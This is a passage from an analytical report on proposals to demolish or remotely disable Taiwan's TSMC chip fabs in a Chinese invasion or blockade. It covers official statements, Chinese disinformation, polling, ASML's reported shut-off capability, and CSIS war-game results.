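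| Colby, May 2023 and February 2024 | Former Pentagon official at a think tank | A Chinese takeover of Taiwan | Not Taiwan alone |

There is no public sign that Washington ever adopted destruction as policy. According to the SOAS China Institute, Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that a scorched-earth plan for TSMC was "not something under consideration", although former officials with Pentagon ties said the Biden administration should draw one up. A secret plan is still possible, since the American plan to demolish Gulf oil facilities stayed out of the newspapers for almost half a century.

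Bloomberg's report is also four years old. In December 2024 Trump nominated Colby as under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's most senior policy post, which he took up the following April. Colby wrote his posts as a private citizen, and the government's plans may differ from what he wrote. Trump told Bloomberg in July 2024, while running for president, that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because "they don't want to lose all those chip plants", McKinney reports. Trump assumed that China values the fabs, but he did not threaten to destroy them.

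### Flournoy's economic objection

Michèle Flournoy, a panelist who had held the same Pentagon policy post from 2009 to 2012, objected to Moulton. She called the idea "terrible", saying that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion within a year and bring manufacturing to a standstill. Her figure is not extreme, since McKinsey estimated that the United States alone would lose $2.5 trillion if no chips left the island.

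Moulton replied that the United States could face the same economic consequences if China seized TSMC. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a House committee in 2024 that an invasion and the seizure of TSMC would be "absolutely devastating" for the United States.

McKinney replied to Flournoy that an invasion would already have done enormous damage. Her $2 trillion figure is the cost of a strike only if the fabs would otherwise have kept supplying the world.

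Her objection is much stronger if Taiwan might survive the invasion, because it could then restart undamaged fabs far sooner than it could build new ones. The words Moulton quoted would mean a strike at the start of the invasion, which would remove the chance of a quick restart. In Colby's version, the strike would come only when China was taking over the island. That risks less, but someone would have to judge that Taiwan had lost while its soldiers were still fighting.

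Given Flournoy's figure, China's leaders could doubt an American threat to destroy the fabs as well as a Taiwanese one. American companies would suffer some of the worst losses, and a president would know that when deciding whether to give the order.

### Taipei's answers

Taiwan's government had rejected demolition before any of these remarks. On 12 October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of the National Security Bureau, told a legislative committee that Taiwan's defence plans did not include destroying TSMC's plants. He thought it unnecessary because the company could not continue production without ASML's machines and other foreign components. Tom's Hardware quoted him as saying that even if China got hold of "the golden hen", "it won't be able to lay golden eggs".

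Chen's answer was politically convenient because it rejected the idea without suggesting that Washington meant Taiwan harm. It is weaker as a forecast, since some Chinese fabs have kept running after losing part of their foreign support.

O'Brien's remarks did not visibly damage his relations with Taiwan's government. On 21 March 2023, eight days after the Semafor interview, President Tsai Ing-wen gave him the Order of Brilliant Star with Special Grand Cordon, one of the country's high honours (Presidential Office, *President Tsai confers decoration on former White House National Security Advisor*, 2023).

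Moulton's comments drew a sharper answer from the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng. He told reporters on 8 May 2023 that anyone who wanted to bomb a facility in Taiwan, even for defensive purposes, had gone beyond the norms of defence. According to Taiwan News, he said the armed forces had a duty to protect the island's people, materials and strategic resources, and would not tolerate others wanting "to bomb this or that". Chiu was answering a question about American bombing and did not say whether Taiwan might disable its own machines.

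Premier Chen Chien-jen and legislators from the ruling and opposition parties said that a video of Moulton's remarks had taken them out of context, FTV News reported. The foreign minister, Joseph Wu, said that media outlets suggesting wide American support for bombing TSMC had fallen prey to Chinese "cognitive warfare", a term used in Taiwan for attempts to manipulate public opinion.

President Lai Ching-te's government took a different line at least once. According to McKinney, within days of the government taking office in May 2024, its technology minister implied that the EUV machines could receive a remote shut-off command. Switching off a machine is much easier for a minister to discuss than blowing up a factory, and it need not involve an American strike.

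TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told the American programme *60 Minutes* that if there was a war, TSMC would be destroyed along with everything else, according to yam News, a Taiwanese news site.

### How Beijing has used the idea

China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles relations with the island, published a full-page rebuttal of the "Broken Nest" article on 23 December 2021. In the headline, the office accused American scholars of inciting Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) to destroy TSMC. The accusation was hostile but fairly close to what the article proposed. The rebuttal also included quotations from the China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper. The newspaper's owner, the Want Want Group, accepted nearly $500 million in Chinese subsidies between 2007 and 2018, according to Dotson (2023), in *Chinese Information Operations against Taiwan*.

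A simpler story spread on social media, in which the United States would destroy TSMC, often without a Chinese invasion first. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, found messages such as "The United States will blow up TSMC" from Chinese actors or accounts. Before Taiwan's local elections in November 2022, other messages claimed that a plane was carrying TSMC off to America and that the DPP was selling the company. The messages thus used both talk of demolition and TSMC's investment in Arizona to accuse the United States of wanting Taiwan's chips and caring little about its people.

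In February 2023 Chinese state media accounts began to discuss a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" that they attributed to the Biden administration. David Sacks, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says Chinese officials then took up the claim. In March the foreign minister, Qin Gang, asked why the United States claimed to want regional peace while "covertly formulating" such a plan. When Tsai honoured O'Brien, a foreign ministry spokesperson said this proved the DPP had been "selling Taiwan away". *US 'chip war' puts Taiwan's semiconductor sector in tough position* (2023), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, presented O'Brien and the 2021 article as signs of growing hysteria among American elites.

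Small changes distorted what Moulton had said. On 6 May 2023 a current affairs programme on China's Southeast Television posted a clip on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The clip started partway through his sentence, leaving out the words that introduced the threat as one idea among several, but it kept his comment that this was not necessarily the best strategy. Moulton accused the Chinese Communist Party of selectively clipping his remarks to undermine the partnership with Taiwan. But the Taiwanese outlet Taiwan News also misquoted him as saying that the United States "should" make the threat.

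On 15 January 2025 Chen Binhua, a spokesman for the Taiwan Affairs Office, said that some Americans saw TSMC as "a piece of meat on the chopping block" that they would destroy if they could not have it. Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025) accurately quoted Colby's line about the decision not being Taiwan's alone. That line is more useful to Beijing than anything the other two Americans said, because Colby openly acknowledged that Taiwan's wishes might not settle the matter.

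By August 2026, Hupan Kanju, a Beijing social media account on Taiwan affairs, was arguing that China should offer three guarantees about TSMC after unification, yam News reported. Political change would not harm the company's right to manage itself or its ability to build up technology, TSMC would gain access to the mainland's huge market, and smaller firms and ordinary families would share in the benefits.

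The account does not represent the government, so its guarantees are not binding. They are interesting mainly because their audience includes professionals who want good careers and families who want stability, and a captor would need those people to keep working. None of the guarantees covers the foreign machines and parts the fabs would also need.

### What researchers of disinformation measured

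Researchers have counted these stories but have had less success measuring their effect. Doublethink Lab collected 2,900 suspicious items from Chinese sources, beginning in December 2021. Many were about TSMC, but others attacked Taiwan's government or claimed that resisting China's military was hopeless, so the total overstates how much of the campaign was about the fabs. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *A brief review of disinformation spread during elections in Taiwan, 2020-2022* found that false stories about defence and the United States were rare in the 2020 presidential election and had become more common by 2022.

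The Information Operations Research Group (IORG), a Taiwanese civil society organisation, made the fullest count in *Defining US Skepticism*. It examined 12 events between 2021 and June 2023, including TSMC's expansion in the United States, and identified 84 "unreasonable or manipulative" narratives that encouraged Taiwan to keep its distance from Washington. It also traced who started and spread each one.

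Actors controlled by the Chinese party-state helped spread 70 of the 84 narratives but created only 28. Actors in Taiwan created 44, slightly more than half. Beijing therefore usually amplified suspicions that Taiwanese politicians, media and anonymous pages had already voiced. IORG traced some of those suspicions to older fears, such as the sense, after America recognized Beijing in 1979, that Taiwan was an orphan among nations.

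Chinese party-state actors took no part in 14 of the narratives, eight of which referred to a war in the Taiwan Strait or a world war. According to IORG, they avoided such stories because these make China look like the aggressor. The same motive may explain why the messages about TSMC so often left out the Chinese invasion that was supposed to come first. However, China did promote stories about war at moments of high tension.

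The numbers depend heavily on IORG's choices. IORG selected the events, decided which narratives were unreasonable and weighted stories equally whether they reached a few hundred people or millions. Its sample also missed some of the campaign. IORG dated the first claim that America would destroy Taiwan to May 2022, but Doublethink Lab had found the claim about blowing up TSMC months earlier.

IORG reported in March 2025 that narratives on this theme had shifted during the 2024 elections in Taiwan and the United States, from calling Taiwan's government America's accomplice to calling it a puppet. Dotson found an older version of this idea in the common claim that Taiwan is an American "chess piece". The Mandarin word, *qizi*, sounds almost the same as the word for a discarded thing. An ally that announced plans to bomb Taiwan's most valuable factories would make that comparison easier to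 believe.

### Acting without Taiwan's consent

Colby argues for a share in the decision because too many other countries depend on the outcome. If China captured working fabs, it could use their chips in weapons aimed at American forces and refuse to sell the chips to anyone else. A defeated Taiwanese government might give those dangers less weight.

But dependence on the fabs is not clearly a reason to destroy them. Japan, South Korea and Europe also need Taiwan's chips, and if that need entitles them to a say in what happens to the fabs, some might want to keep them running under almost any owner. The Taiwanese would suffer the most direct harm. A strike by a country that had promised to help them could kill people at the plants, and the survivors would lose their livelihoods.

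A strike would also depend on Washington's willingness to fight China. If American forces were already defending Taiwan, bombing the fabs would add little to the danger of a wider war, but Taiwan might still win and need them. If the United States had stayed out, China would be more likely to capture the fabs, but bombing them could start the war Washington had chosen to avoid. The threat is therefore least believable if the United States stays out, which is also when Taiwan is most likely to lose.

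American forces could probably hit buildings as large as fabs without Taiwanese help, but they would need that help for almost everything else. Taiwan's soldiers would have to share information, open airfields and hold out until reinforcements arrived. If Chiu meant what he said, they would also have to guard the fabs against American forces. A government that feared an American strike might hide its plans from Washington just when the two most needed to coordinate.

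Talk of a strike could do some of this damage in peacetime, as Sacks warned, and the invented example used for the 2021 proposal shows how little of it would undo the deterrent. In that example, a threat that China fully believes lowers its payoff from attacking from 23 to 18, below the 20 it gets from peace. China's expected cost of war is 72. If the threat made the Taiwanese less willing to resist and that cost fell by more than 2, or about 3%, China would attack after all. If it fell by more than 5, or about 7%, attacking would be more attractive than if nobody had threatened the fabs.

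### What polls say about trust and resistance

Published polls offer only indirect evidence of how Taiwanese would react to such a strike. Many Taiwanese already worry about American motives. Dotson cites a February 2023 poll in which 38.1% agreed that growing American support would eventually push Taiwan towards war, while 53.4% disagreed. The poll came out before O'Brien's interview and Moulton's panel, so it doesn't measure the effect of their remarks.

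In a poll that the Foundation for the People published in February 2025, more than 80% of respondents opposed transferring TSMC's advanced technology to the United States, the Taipei Times reported. A majority regarded the chip industry as a silicon shield, according to another Taipei Times report on the poll. The foundation's chairman, Johnny Chiang, is a senior opposition politician, which may have influenced the choice of questions. People who object to sharing the technology would probably object even more to an ally bombing the factories, though moving an industry in peacetime is a different choice from denying it to a conqueror.

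Polls differ on how many Taiwanese expect American military help. Just over half of respondents thought the United States would send its military, according to DW's *Most Taiwanese would defend island against China, poll finds* (2024). Five months later, Taiwan News' *39% of Taiwanese expect US troop support if China invades* (2025) gave a much lower figure. The pollsters may have asked different questions, so the gap does not prove that confidence fell.

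The best evidence against Sacks's fear is a March 2026 survey by Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. The Taipei Times reported that 58.7% of respondents said they would resist a Chinese attack "at all costs" even if the United States sent no forces, compared with 56.5% if it did. If most people's answers hardly depend on American troops, careless remarks by American politicians may not change many of them either.

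But an ally staying out of a war is different from an ally attacking the country's main industry, and people who say they would fight may not do so. Wen-Chin Wu, an Academia Sinica researcher who has run several waves of national security surveys, found that willingness to fight varied with age and with how the question was framed. He also found that debates about TSMC's investments had become closely linked to how people thought about defence, according to Stanford FSI's *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*.

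Taipei could reduce the damage to trust by agreeing in advance to an American strike under conditions it chose, such as the loss of the science parks where the fabs stand. A public agreement would deter China most, but Taiwan's leaders would have to defend it to voters who oppose even letting the technology leave Taiwan. A secret agreement would avoid that debate but would not deter China, and if it leaked, Beijing could point to a real plan for the first time.

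## Switching off lithography machines from a distance

Few Taiwanese leaders could defend an agreement to let an ally bomb the fabs. Switching off the machines inside them would be easier to accept. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could already do this from abroad.

### What Bloomberg's sources said

On 21 May 2024, the day after Lai Ching-te became president, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded. The Taipei Times carried a short version, and the South African technology site TechCentral ran a longer one.

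The story relied on anonymous sources. Two of them said American officials had privately asked their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts what would happen to the industry in an attack. Two others said the Dutch government had met ASML about the danger, and that the company had assured officials it could disable the machines remotely. They also said the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks.

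According to the sources, ASML could force a shut-off as part of its regular servicing and updates of EUV machines. The story omits how long a machine would stay off, whether anyone had tried this on a working machine, and who would give the order. According to the story, both companies can shut the machines off, but it describes only ASML's method. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself under a joint service contract, which gives it access to the machines' systems, so it may have its own way to stop them.

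ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House, the Pentagon and the US Commerce Department did not reply. ASML also declined to comment to TNW (2024), a technology news site. ASML's silence is weak evidence either way, because confirming that the switch exists would alarm customers, and denying it would remove something that might make China hesitate.

Mark Liu was talking about the fabs' dependence on foreign suppliers when he said nobody could control TSMC by force. Bloomberg also treated his remark as a hint about the switch, though he did not mention a shut-off.

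### What officials said afterwards

Two days after the story appeared, a lawmaker asked Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, about it. "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," he answered, as Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024) reported. He added that the same was true of any online machine in any industry. His answer supports the idea that remote shut-off is possible, but does not confirm that ASML has built such a feature or agreed to use it.

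McKinney took the two reports as a sign that Taiwan and its Dutch supplier had adopted a modified version of his 2021 proposal and were "actively messaging" it. He also wrote that the Dutch government had practised using the switch. Both claims go beyond the evidence. Bloomberg reported only that the Dutch had simulated an invasion, and neither ASML nor the Dutch trade ministry would discuss the switch on the record.

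Chinese commentators found the story plausible. Luo Guozhao, the founder of a Chinese technology company, told Global Times that disabling a lithography machine remotely was not technically difficult, because many machines already connect to their makers for upgrades and fault diagnosis. He said people in the industry knew this but did not discuss it openly because it would damage a company's image. Luo did not claim to have seen ASML's software, so he was also describing what is possible in general.

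ASML's 2026 statements about monitoring its EUV machines online, made during the dispute over a machine allegedly in China, are consistent with the claim that it can switch them off remotely. They don't prove it, because being able to monitor a machine doesn't necessarily mean being able to stop it.

The Dutch government is unlikely to settle the matter in public. In July 2026 the trade minister told a lawmaker who had asked about the same dispute that the cabinet does not publicly discuss its contacts with individual companies or other countries (Sjoerdsma 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*).

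ASML already monitors the machines and sends them software, so it can probably stop one that is connected and working normally. It is much less certain that ASML could keep the machine off once a captor's engineers had months to work on it.

### Disabling compared with demolition

The table compares a remote shut-off, as Bloomberg's sources described it, with the demolition of the fabs by Taiwan or an ally.

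| | Remote shut-off | Demolition |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Nearly all the machines at once, if the connection works | Slower, because people or weapons have to reach every fab |
| Reversibility | ASML could probably restart machines that stayed in good condition | Rebuilding would take years |
| Cost of an accident | Lost output until the machines restart | The fab itself, and perhaps lives |
| Likely blame | Shared between ASML, the Dutch government and whoever asked them to act | Falls on whoever destroyed the fabs |
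| Who decides | ASML and the Dutch government, perhaps also TSMC | Taiwan's government or an ally |

McKinney thinks a shut-off, which he calls a "soft kill", would in some respects be a cleaner way to deter China. He says it could happen almost simultaneously across the fabs and would not be triggered by accident. The claim about accidents is too strong, because software can also fail or receive a false order. But TSMC recovered from the 2018 virus within three days, so an accidental shut-off might do far less damage than an accidental demolition.

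As an example with invented numbers, suppose a false alarm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that demolition would mean losing three years of output while a shut-off would mean losing two weeks. The average loss would be about 11 days of output a year with demolition and a little over three hours with a shut-off.

A restart might take longer than that during a war, because a fab that lost power for weeks could deteriorate. A shut-off is therefore easy to reverse only if the rest of the fab survives.

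Beijing might not give Taiwan's partners much credit for disabling the machines remotely instead of blowing up the factories. On 15 May 2024, six days before Bloomberg's story, the Taiwan Affairs Office spokesman Chen Binhua denounced American talk of "blowing up TSMC", "sabotaging TSMC's equipment" and "remotely paralysing TSMC" in the same sentence. He said the United States would discard anything in Taiwan when it suited American interests.

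### Why disabling may be easier to believe

Yadav and Reason, who thought an evacuation of the engineers unlikely, concluded that a Taiwanese threat to demolish the fabs would have limited credibility and that a threat to disable important equipment would be more credible. They meant sabotage by people inside the fabs, not a remote switch. Their latest sources are from 2023, before Bloomberg's story.

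They thought a demolition threat would work best if Taiwan made it early, as an invasion began or while China was openly threatening one, so that China's leaders could reconsider before committing most of their forces. But they expected those leaders to regard the threat as weak and to care more about Taiwan itself than about the fabs.

Yadav and Reason doubted that Taiwan's leaders would go through with demolition. President Tsai Ing-wen called for a "calm and confident" Taiwan in her National Day address in October 2023. They took this to mean that her government would rather hold on and see how a war developed than destroy its main industry. One speech is weak evidence of what a government would do under attack, and Tsai has since left office.

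Destroying the fabs could inspire Taiwanese people as an act of defiance, but Yadav and Reason thought it could also badly damage morale. China could claim that it had tried to preserve the industry while "separatists" chose to destroy it. The United States would have less material reason to launch a counter-offensive if the fabs were gone. Yadav and Reason added that the industry might never recover, and pointed to Japan, which has struggled to regain the position its chipmakers lost in the 1990s. Japan is an imperfect comparison because its companies lost customers to competitors, while Taiwan would be rebuilding after a war.

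They also took Chen Ming-tong's remark about the golden hen as evidence that Taipei preferred disabling the fabs to demolishing them. But Chen was talking about the fabs' dependence on foreign machines and parts, so the remark doesn't show that Taiwan planned to sabotage anything.

Their main conclusion is still reasonable. Disabling the machines would leave the buildings and much of the equipment intact, so Taiwan would lose less by carrying out the threat, and China would have more reason to believe it.

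Reversibility weakens the threat, because China would lose less too. McKinney wanted the threat to mean "no functional fabs for invading forces, ever", which a shut-off that ASML can reverse does not guarantee. After a conquest, China could hope to negotiate to have the machines switched back on, or wait until other countries wanted chips badly enough to agree.

### Acting early or late

Yadav and Reason saw a timing problem with both methods. If Taiwan disables the machines early and then repels the invasion, it will have damaged an industry it could have kept. If it waits until it has almost lost, Chinese troops may reach the fabs first and prevent the sabotage. They thought it best to wait until defeat was near, but recognised that Taiwan might act earlier to avoid losing the chance. Taiwan would have less reason to act early if it had a better chance of winning.

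A simple calculation shows how reversibility affects the choice between acting early and waiting. Let w be the probability that Taiwan holds out, D the damage it does to its own industry by acting, c the probability that it can no longer act if it waits until defeat is near, and G the harm if China gets working fabs. Taiwan's expected loss is wD if it acts early, because the damage matters to it only if it keeps the fabs, and (1 − w)cG if it waits.

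The table uses invented numbers, with w = 0.4, c = 0.3, G = 50, and damage of 100 from demolition and 5 from a reversible shut-off.

| Method | Average cost of acting early | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demolition | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 50 = 9 | Wait |
| Reversible shut-off | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 × 50 = 9 | Act early |

Taiwan would wait to demolish the fabs, accepting some risk that China captures them, but it could shut off the machines as soon as the invasion began and switch them back on if it won. Even if the shut-off had only a 50% chance of keeping the machines from China, acting early would prevent a loss of 4.5 and cause a loss of 2.

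The sabotage that Yadav and Reason had in mind would fall between the two, because people would have to repair the damage. A remote shut-off solves more of the timing problem if ASML is willing to use it and the order gets through.

### Why a Dutch switch may be more credible

McKinney argued that involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. Unlike a defeated Taiwanese government, ASML's managers and Dutch ministers would not live under the occupation, so they would have less reason to relent.

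Using the switch would also be consistent with Dutch policy. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+. It has kept these machines out of China ever since. If the Netherlands did nothing after an invasion, China would control TSMC's EUV machines, the largest collection in the world. The Dutch government would probably want to prevent that.

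But ASML would risk a large part of its business. The Economist reported that sales of DUV machines and related services to China made up about a third of its revenue in 2025. According to IO+, Beijing issued decrees in 2026 that let it heavily punish foreign firms for breaking contracts to obey another country's sanctions. China could threaten ASML with these penalties or restrict exports of raw materials to Europe. Such threats would matter less if war had already ended most trade with China, but ASML might still hope to return to the Chinese market afterwards.

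The Netherlands also opposes the MATCH Act, the American bill on DUV machines in China, which shows that Dutch and American leaders can disagree about how much business to give up to hold China back. This opposition does not show that the Netherlands would refuse to act in a war, since the bill concerns older machines and would apply in peacetime.

### Who would make the decision

Leaving the shutdown to ASML and the Dutch government may make the threat more credible, but it also takes the decision away from Taiwan. Taiwan's government could ask ASML to switch off the machines, but Bloomberg's story does not suggest that it could order the company to do so or prevent it from doing so. The Dutch government might refuse because it feared Chinese retaliation, or it might act while Taiwan still needed the fabs, perhaps to pay for the war or to keep its allies interested.

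The United States would probably try to influence the decision. According to Bloomberg, American officials asked ASML to cancel some shipments of DUV machines to China before Dutch export restrictions took effect. In a war, they might press for an early shut-off while Taiwan wanted to wait. Taiwanese people could then see the switch as another way for Washington to decide what happens to their industry, even without bombing.

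The three governments could agree beforehand on who may give the order and when. For example, ASML might act only if Taiwan's government asked, or if Chinese troops entered a science park and nobody in the government could be reached. The second condition would prevent a captured government from blocking the order. But China might then try to cut off or impersonate Taiwan's leaders, and officials abroad would have to judge from incomplete reports whether the fabs had been captured.

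TSMC might also object to the arrangement. ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, but a customer could still worry about a supplier with the power to stop its production. Bloomberg's sources said the shut-off applied to the whole EUV line, so buyers outside Taiwan would have the same worry. Xiang Ligang, chair of the Zhongguancun Information Consumption Alliance, a Chinese industry group, told Global Times that if ASML made such a threat, customers around the world would trust it less. Customers could not easily buy EUV machines elsewhere, but they might demand more control over the software.

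### Cut cables and jammed signals

A remote shut-off order works only if it reaches the machine. McKinney, who favours the shut-off, considers this its main weakness. In December 2024 he wrote that 15 undersea fibre-optic cables connected Taiwan to the internet. Both cables to Matsu, a group of Taiwan's outlying islands, were cut in early 2023, and Taiwan suspected Chinese ships. If China cut the main island's cables before an invasion and also used cyberattacks and jamming, ASML would probably struggle to send the order.

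Satellites could provide another route, but McKinney thought the service Taiwan was acquiring from Eutelsat's OneWeb was inadequate. Unlike satellites in Starlink and Amazon's Project Kuiper, OneWeb's cannot pass data to one another, which makes its service easier to jam. McKinney urged Taiwan to get access to Starlink or Kuiper soon. Taiwan's satellite links may have changed since he wrote.

China would need to block communications only until its troops controlled the fabs and could disconnect the machines themselves. The advantage of a nearly simultaneous shut-off would then be lost, unless ASML sent the order before the cables failed. ASML might therefore have to act before an invasion was certain, although a mistaken shut-off would do much less harm than a mistaken demolition.

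A few doubts could change China's decision in the earlier invented example. When China valued taking Taiwan at 100, it stayed at peace only if it thought sabotage had at least a 60% chance of stopping fabs that would otherwise have kept running. Suppose China sees a 90% chance that ASML would send the order, an 80% chance that it would arrive, and an 80% chance that the machines would then stay off. The combined chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, so China attacks. If better communications raise the chance of the order arriving to 90%, the combined chance rises to about 65%, and China stays at peace.

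### A lock that engages when contact is lost

Hypothetically, a machine could get around this problem by locking itself if it went too long without contact from ASML. ASML says it can detect a lost connection, but neither Bloomberg's story nor the company's published remarks about monitoring describe such a lock.

With this design, cutting Taiwan's cables would start the shut-off instead of preventing it. The design would also make the threat easier to carry out, because nobody would have to give an order during the invasion. ASML would only have to refuse to unlock machines in an occupied fab. That would probably take less resolve than switching off a customer's machines, since ASML already refuses to sell and service some equipment under export controls.

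The main danger would be a false alarm in peacetime, because earthquakes, ships' anchors and software faults can also break a connection. Letting the machines run longer without contact would make false alarms less frequent, but it would also give a captor more time to use the machines or look for a way around the lock.

As an invented example, suppose accidents cut off all contact in 5% of years, with half of these breaks lasting more than a day and a tenth lasting more than two weeks. If the machines lock after one day without contact, there is about a 40% chance that an accident will lock them at least once in 20 years. If they lock after two weeks, the chance is about 10%. Each accidental lock could stop much of the world's supply of advanced chips until contact returned.

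China could also exploit the lock without invading. It could make TSMC's machines shut down by cutting the cables and jamming satellites, and still deny that it had attacked the fabs. Taiwan would bear the loss that the lock was meant to impose on an invader. Letting Taiwan's government postpone the lock would prevent this, but an invader could then force officials to postpone it too.

### What a captor could still do

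A captor would have the machines and as much time as it needed to work on them. Critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese companies could dismantle and copy the DUV machines they already have, according to IO+. Chinese engineers might try the same with locked EUV machines. EUV machines are harder to understand and run, but removing a software lock might be much easier than building a machine, because all the parts would still be there. No public evidence shows how well such a lock would resist attempts to remove it.

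Even if the captor got past the lock, it would need ASML's spare parts and service. The shut-off would therefore matter most in the first months after an invasion, when the captor could otherwise run the machines on stocks left in the fabs. If restoring a machine took six months, some of the chemicals in those stocks might have expired, and parts of the fab could have deteriorated.

The reported shut-off covers only EUV machines. If those machines stayed off, TSMC's processes at 5 nm and finer would stop, including the ones used for the newest AI chips. Together, those processes brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The other 31% came from older processes, many of which use DUV machines. A captor might keep the older processes running to make chips for cars, weapons and ordinary electronics.

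Wu's answer in May 2024 implied that other connected machines could also be stopped remotely. If their makers have this ability, they could stop the older lines as well. But the machines come from many companies in several countries, and each company or its government would have to agree.

Yadav and Reason pointed out that engineers in the fabs have the knowledge and access to disable equipment, and might do so as an act of resistance even if Taipei wanted to wait. China therefore could not be sure of capturing working fabs even if Taiwan's government promised to leave them intact. Taiwan could also defeat an invasion and still lose the fabs, because a few frightened or angry engineers might have disabled them during the fighting.

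Some engineers might protect the machines, or help a captor get past a lock, to keep their jobs. A remote shut-off does not need their cooperation at first, but once the captor tried to undo it, the engineers who knew the machines best could help or obstruct the work.

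## Blockade or destruction instead of capture, and the effect of the AI boom

A plan to lock or demolish the fabs can influence China only if China wants them to keep working. China might blockade Taiwan until the Taiwanese government gave in, and accept that the fabs would stop in the meantime. It might even want them to stop, if it thought the United States would lose more than China would. In either case, a threat to wreck the fabs would do little to deter China.

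At the end of December 2025, China held an exercise, "Justice Mission 2025", that effectively simulated blocking the routes to Taiwan's main ports, according to an Institute for the Study of War report covered by the Taipei Times. Exercises and doctrine suggest that a joint blockade is Beijing's leading war plan, according to *Securing Cyber and Space*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. But many of the preparations would also serve an invasion. New landing ships and mobile piers have improved China's ability to blockade or invade Taiwan with little warning, according to *Taiwan* (2025), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report to Congress.

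### Taking over TSMC without landing

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), an essay for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes how China could gain control of TSMC without landing troops. The scenario begins on 1 May 2027 with live-fire exercises around Taiwan that stop and start for months. Beijing tells ships to call at Chinese ports or wait off the Chinese coast for inspection, and aircraft to land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou. Many shippers stay away on their insurers' advice. Meanwhile, Xi Jinping assures the chipmakers' main suppliers and customers that shipments to and from the fabs are safe, as are fuel shipments to the power plants that serve them.

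By 1 August food and fuel are running low, unemployment is rising, and the US Navy has not challenged the exclusion zones. TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. The heads of SMIC and of China's state chip fund call TSMC's chairman and offer to buy 51% of the company with Chinese state money, which would cost about $153 billion at the reduced price. China will protect all traffic to the island if TSMC and Taipei agree, but the exercises may go on for weeks or months if they refuse.

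None of the sabotage plans fits this case well. A device triggered only by a confirmed invasion would never go off, and Taiwan's government would have to wreck a working industry to stop a share sale. The foreign suppliers could still refuse to serve the new owner, but Collins and Erickson doubt the suppliers would. They point out that the United States avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for more than a year because it feared the cost at home, and they think TSMC matters several times as much as that oil. If China kept selling chips to American companies, those companies would have reason to lobby against cutting TSMC off.

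Collins and Erickson call the scenario a "low-probability, high-impact contingency", and several parts of it look difficult. TSMC's chairman could not sell other people's shares. When the essay appeared, American investors held 41% of the shares traded in Taiwan and 68% of the certificates traded in New York. Unless TSMC issued new shares, a buyer who got none from Americans would need at least 86% of the remaining shares. Fuel that China let through for the fabs' power plants would also power Taiwanese homes, unless the government reserved the electricity for the fabs.

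Even then, the new owner might end up with a less productive company. Collins and Erickson write that a little "quiet quitting" could devastate production, because TSMC relies on engineers who do more than they have to. They also suggest legal defences. Taiwan's government could hold a "golden share", which would let it veto a takeover, and employees could own stock that became void if China gained control. An American court or regulator might cancel sales made under military pressure. The golden share is the least convincing of these, since the blockade is meant to make the government agree to a takeover.

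### What the war games assumed

Cancian and Heginbotham's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) describes an invasion game that CSIS designed and ran 24 times. In most scenarios, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the landing, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of personnel, and the fighting devastated Taiwan's economy. Outcomes ranged from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory, according to Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023).

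The game mainly measured whether Taiwan stayed autonomous, not what happened to its fabs, but its results still bear on when to use sabotage. In most scenarios, if Taiwan had demolished its fabs at the first landing, it would have destroyed an industry that it could have kept, or at least repaired.

CSIS's later blockade games modelled chip production directly. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 of them, set in 2028. In 21, the organisers fixed how far each side could escalate, from coast guards boarding merchant ships up to strikes on the Chinese mainland, and played through 20 weeks. In the other five, outside experts chose how far to escalate over three to five weeks of game time.

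In war games, Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade by China's coast guard and militia, but not one by its military. Chinese submarines and mines destroyed 40% of inbound ships when the United States stayed out. When it intervened, convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with heavy losses. Two of the five free-play games ended in a general war, with missiles hitting the Chinese mainland, Guam and Japan. The organisers named no winners, because a blockade works only if the target gives in, and they could not know how much hardship Taiwan would bear.

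If no ships got through, Taiwan's electricity production would fall to about 20% of normal in the ninth week, when coal ran out, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a presentation of its results. In the model, chipmakers had priority over other industries for electricity until the shortage threatened people's health and safety.

| Electricity, compared with normal | Other manufacturing | Chips and electronics |
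|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mostly continues, with cuts to steel and construction | Protected |
| 60% | Runs at about 60% of capacity, with deeper cuts to steel | Protected |
| 40% | Continues at a much lower level | Lose 44% of their electricity but keep producing |
| 20% | Stops | Have 8% of their normal electricity, so nearly all production stops |

The organisers assumed that shortages of materials would not limit chip production, because the materials take up little space. Chipmakers would need priority access to both water and power, flights to export finished chips, and either special permits or military aircraft to bring in hazardous chemicals. China could stop those flights, so this part of the model depends on how tight the blockade is.

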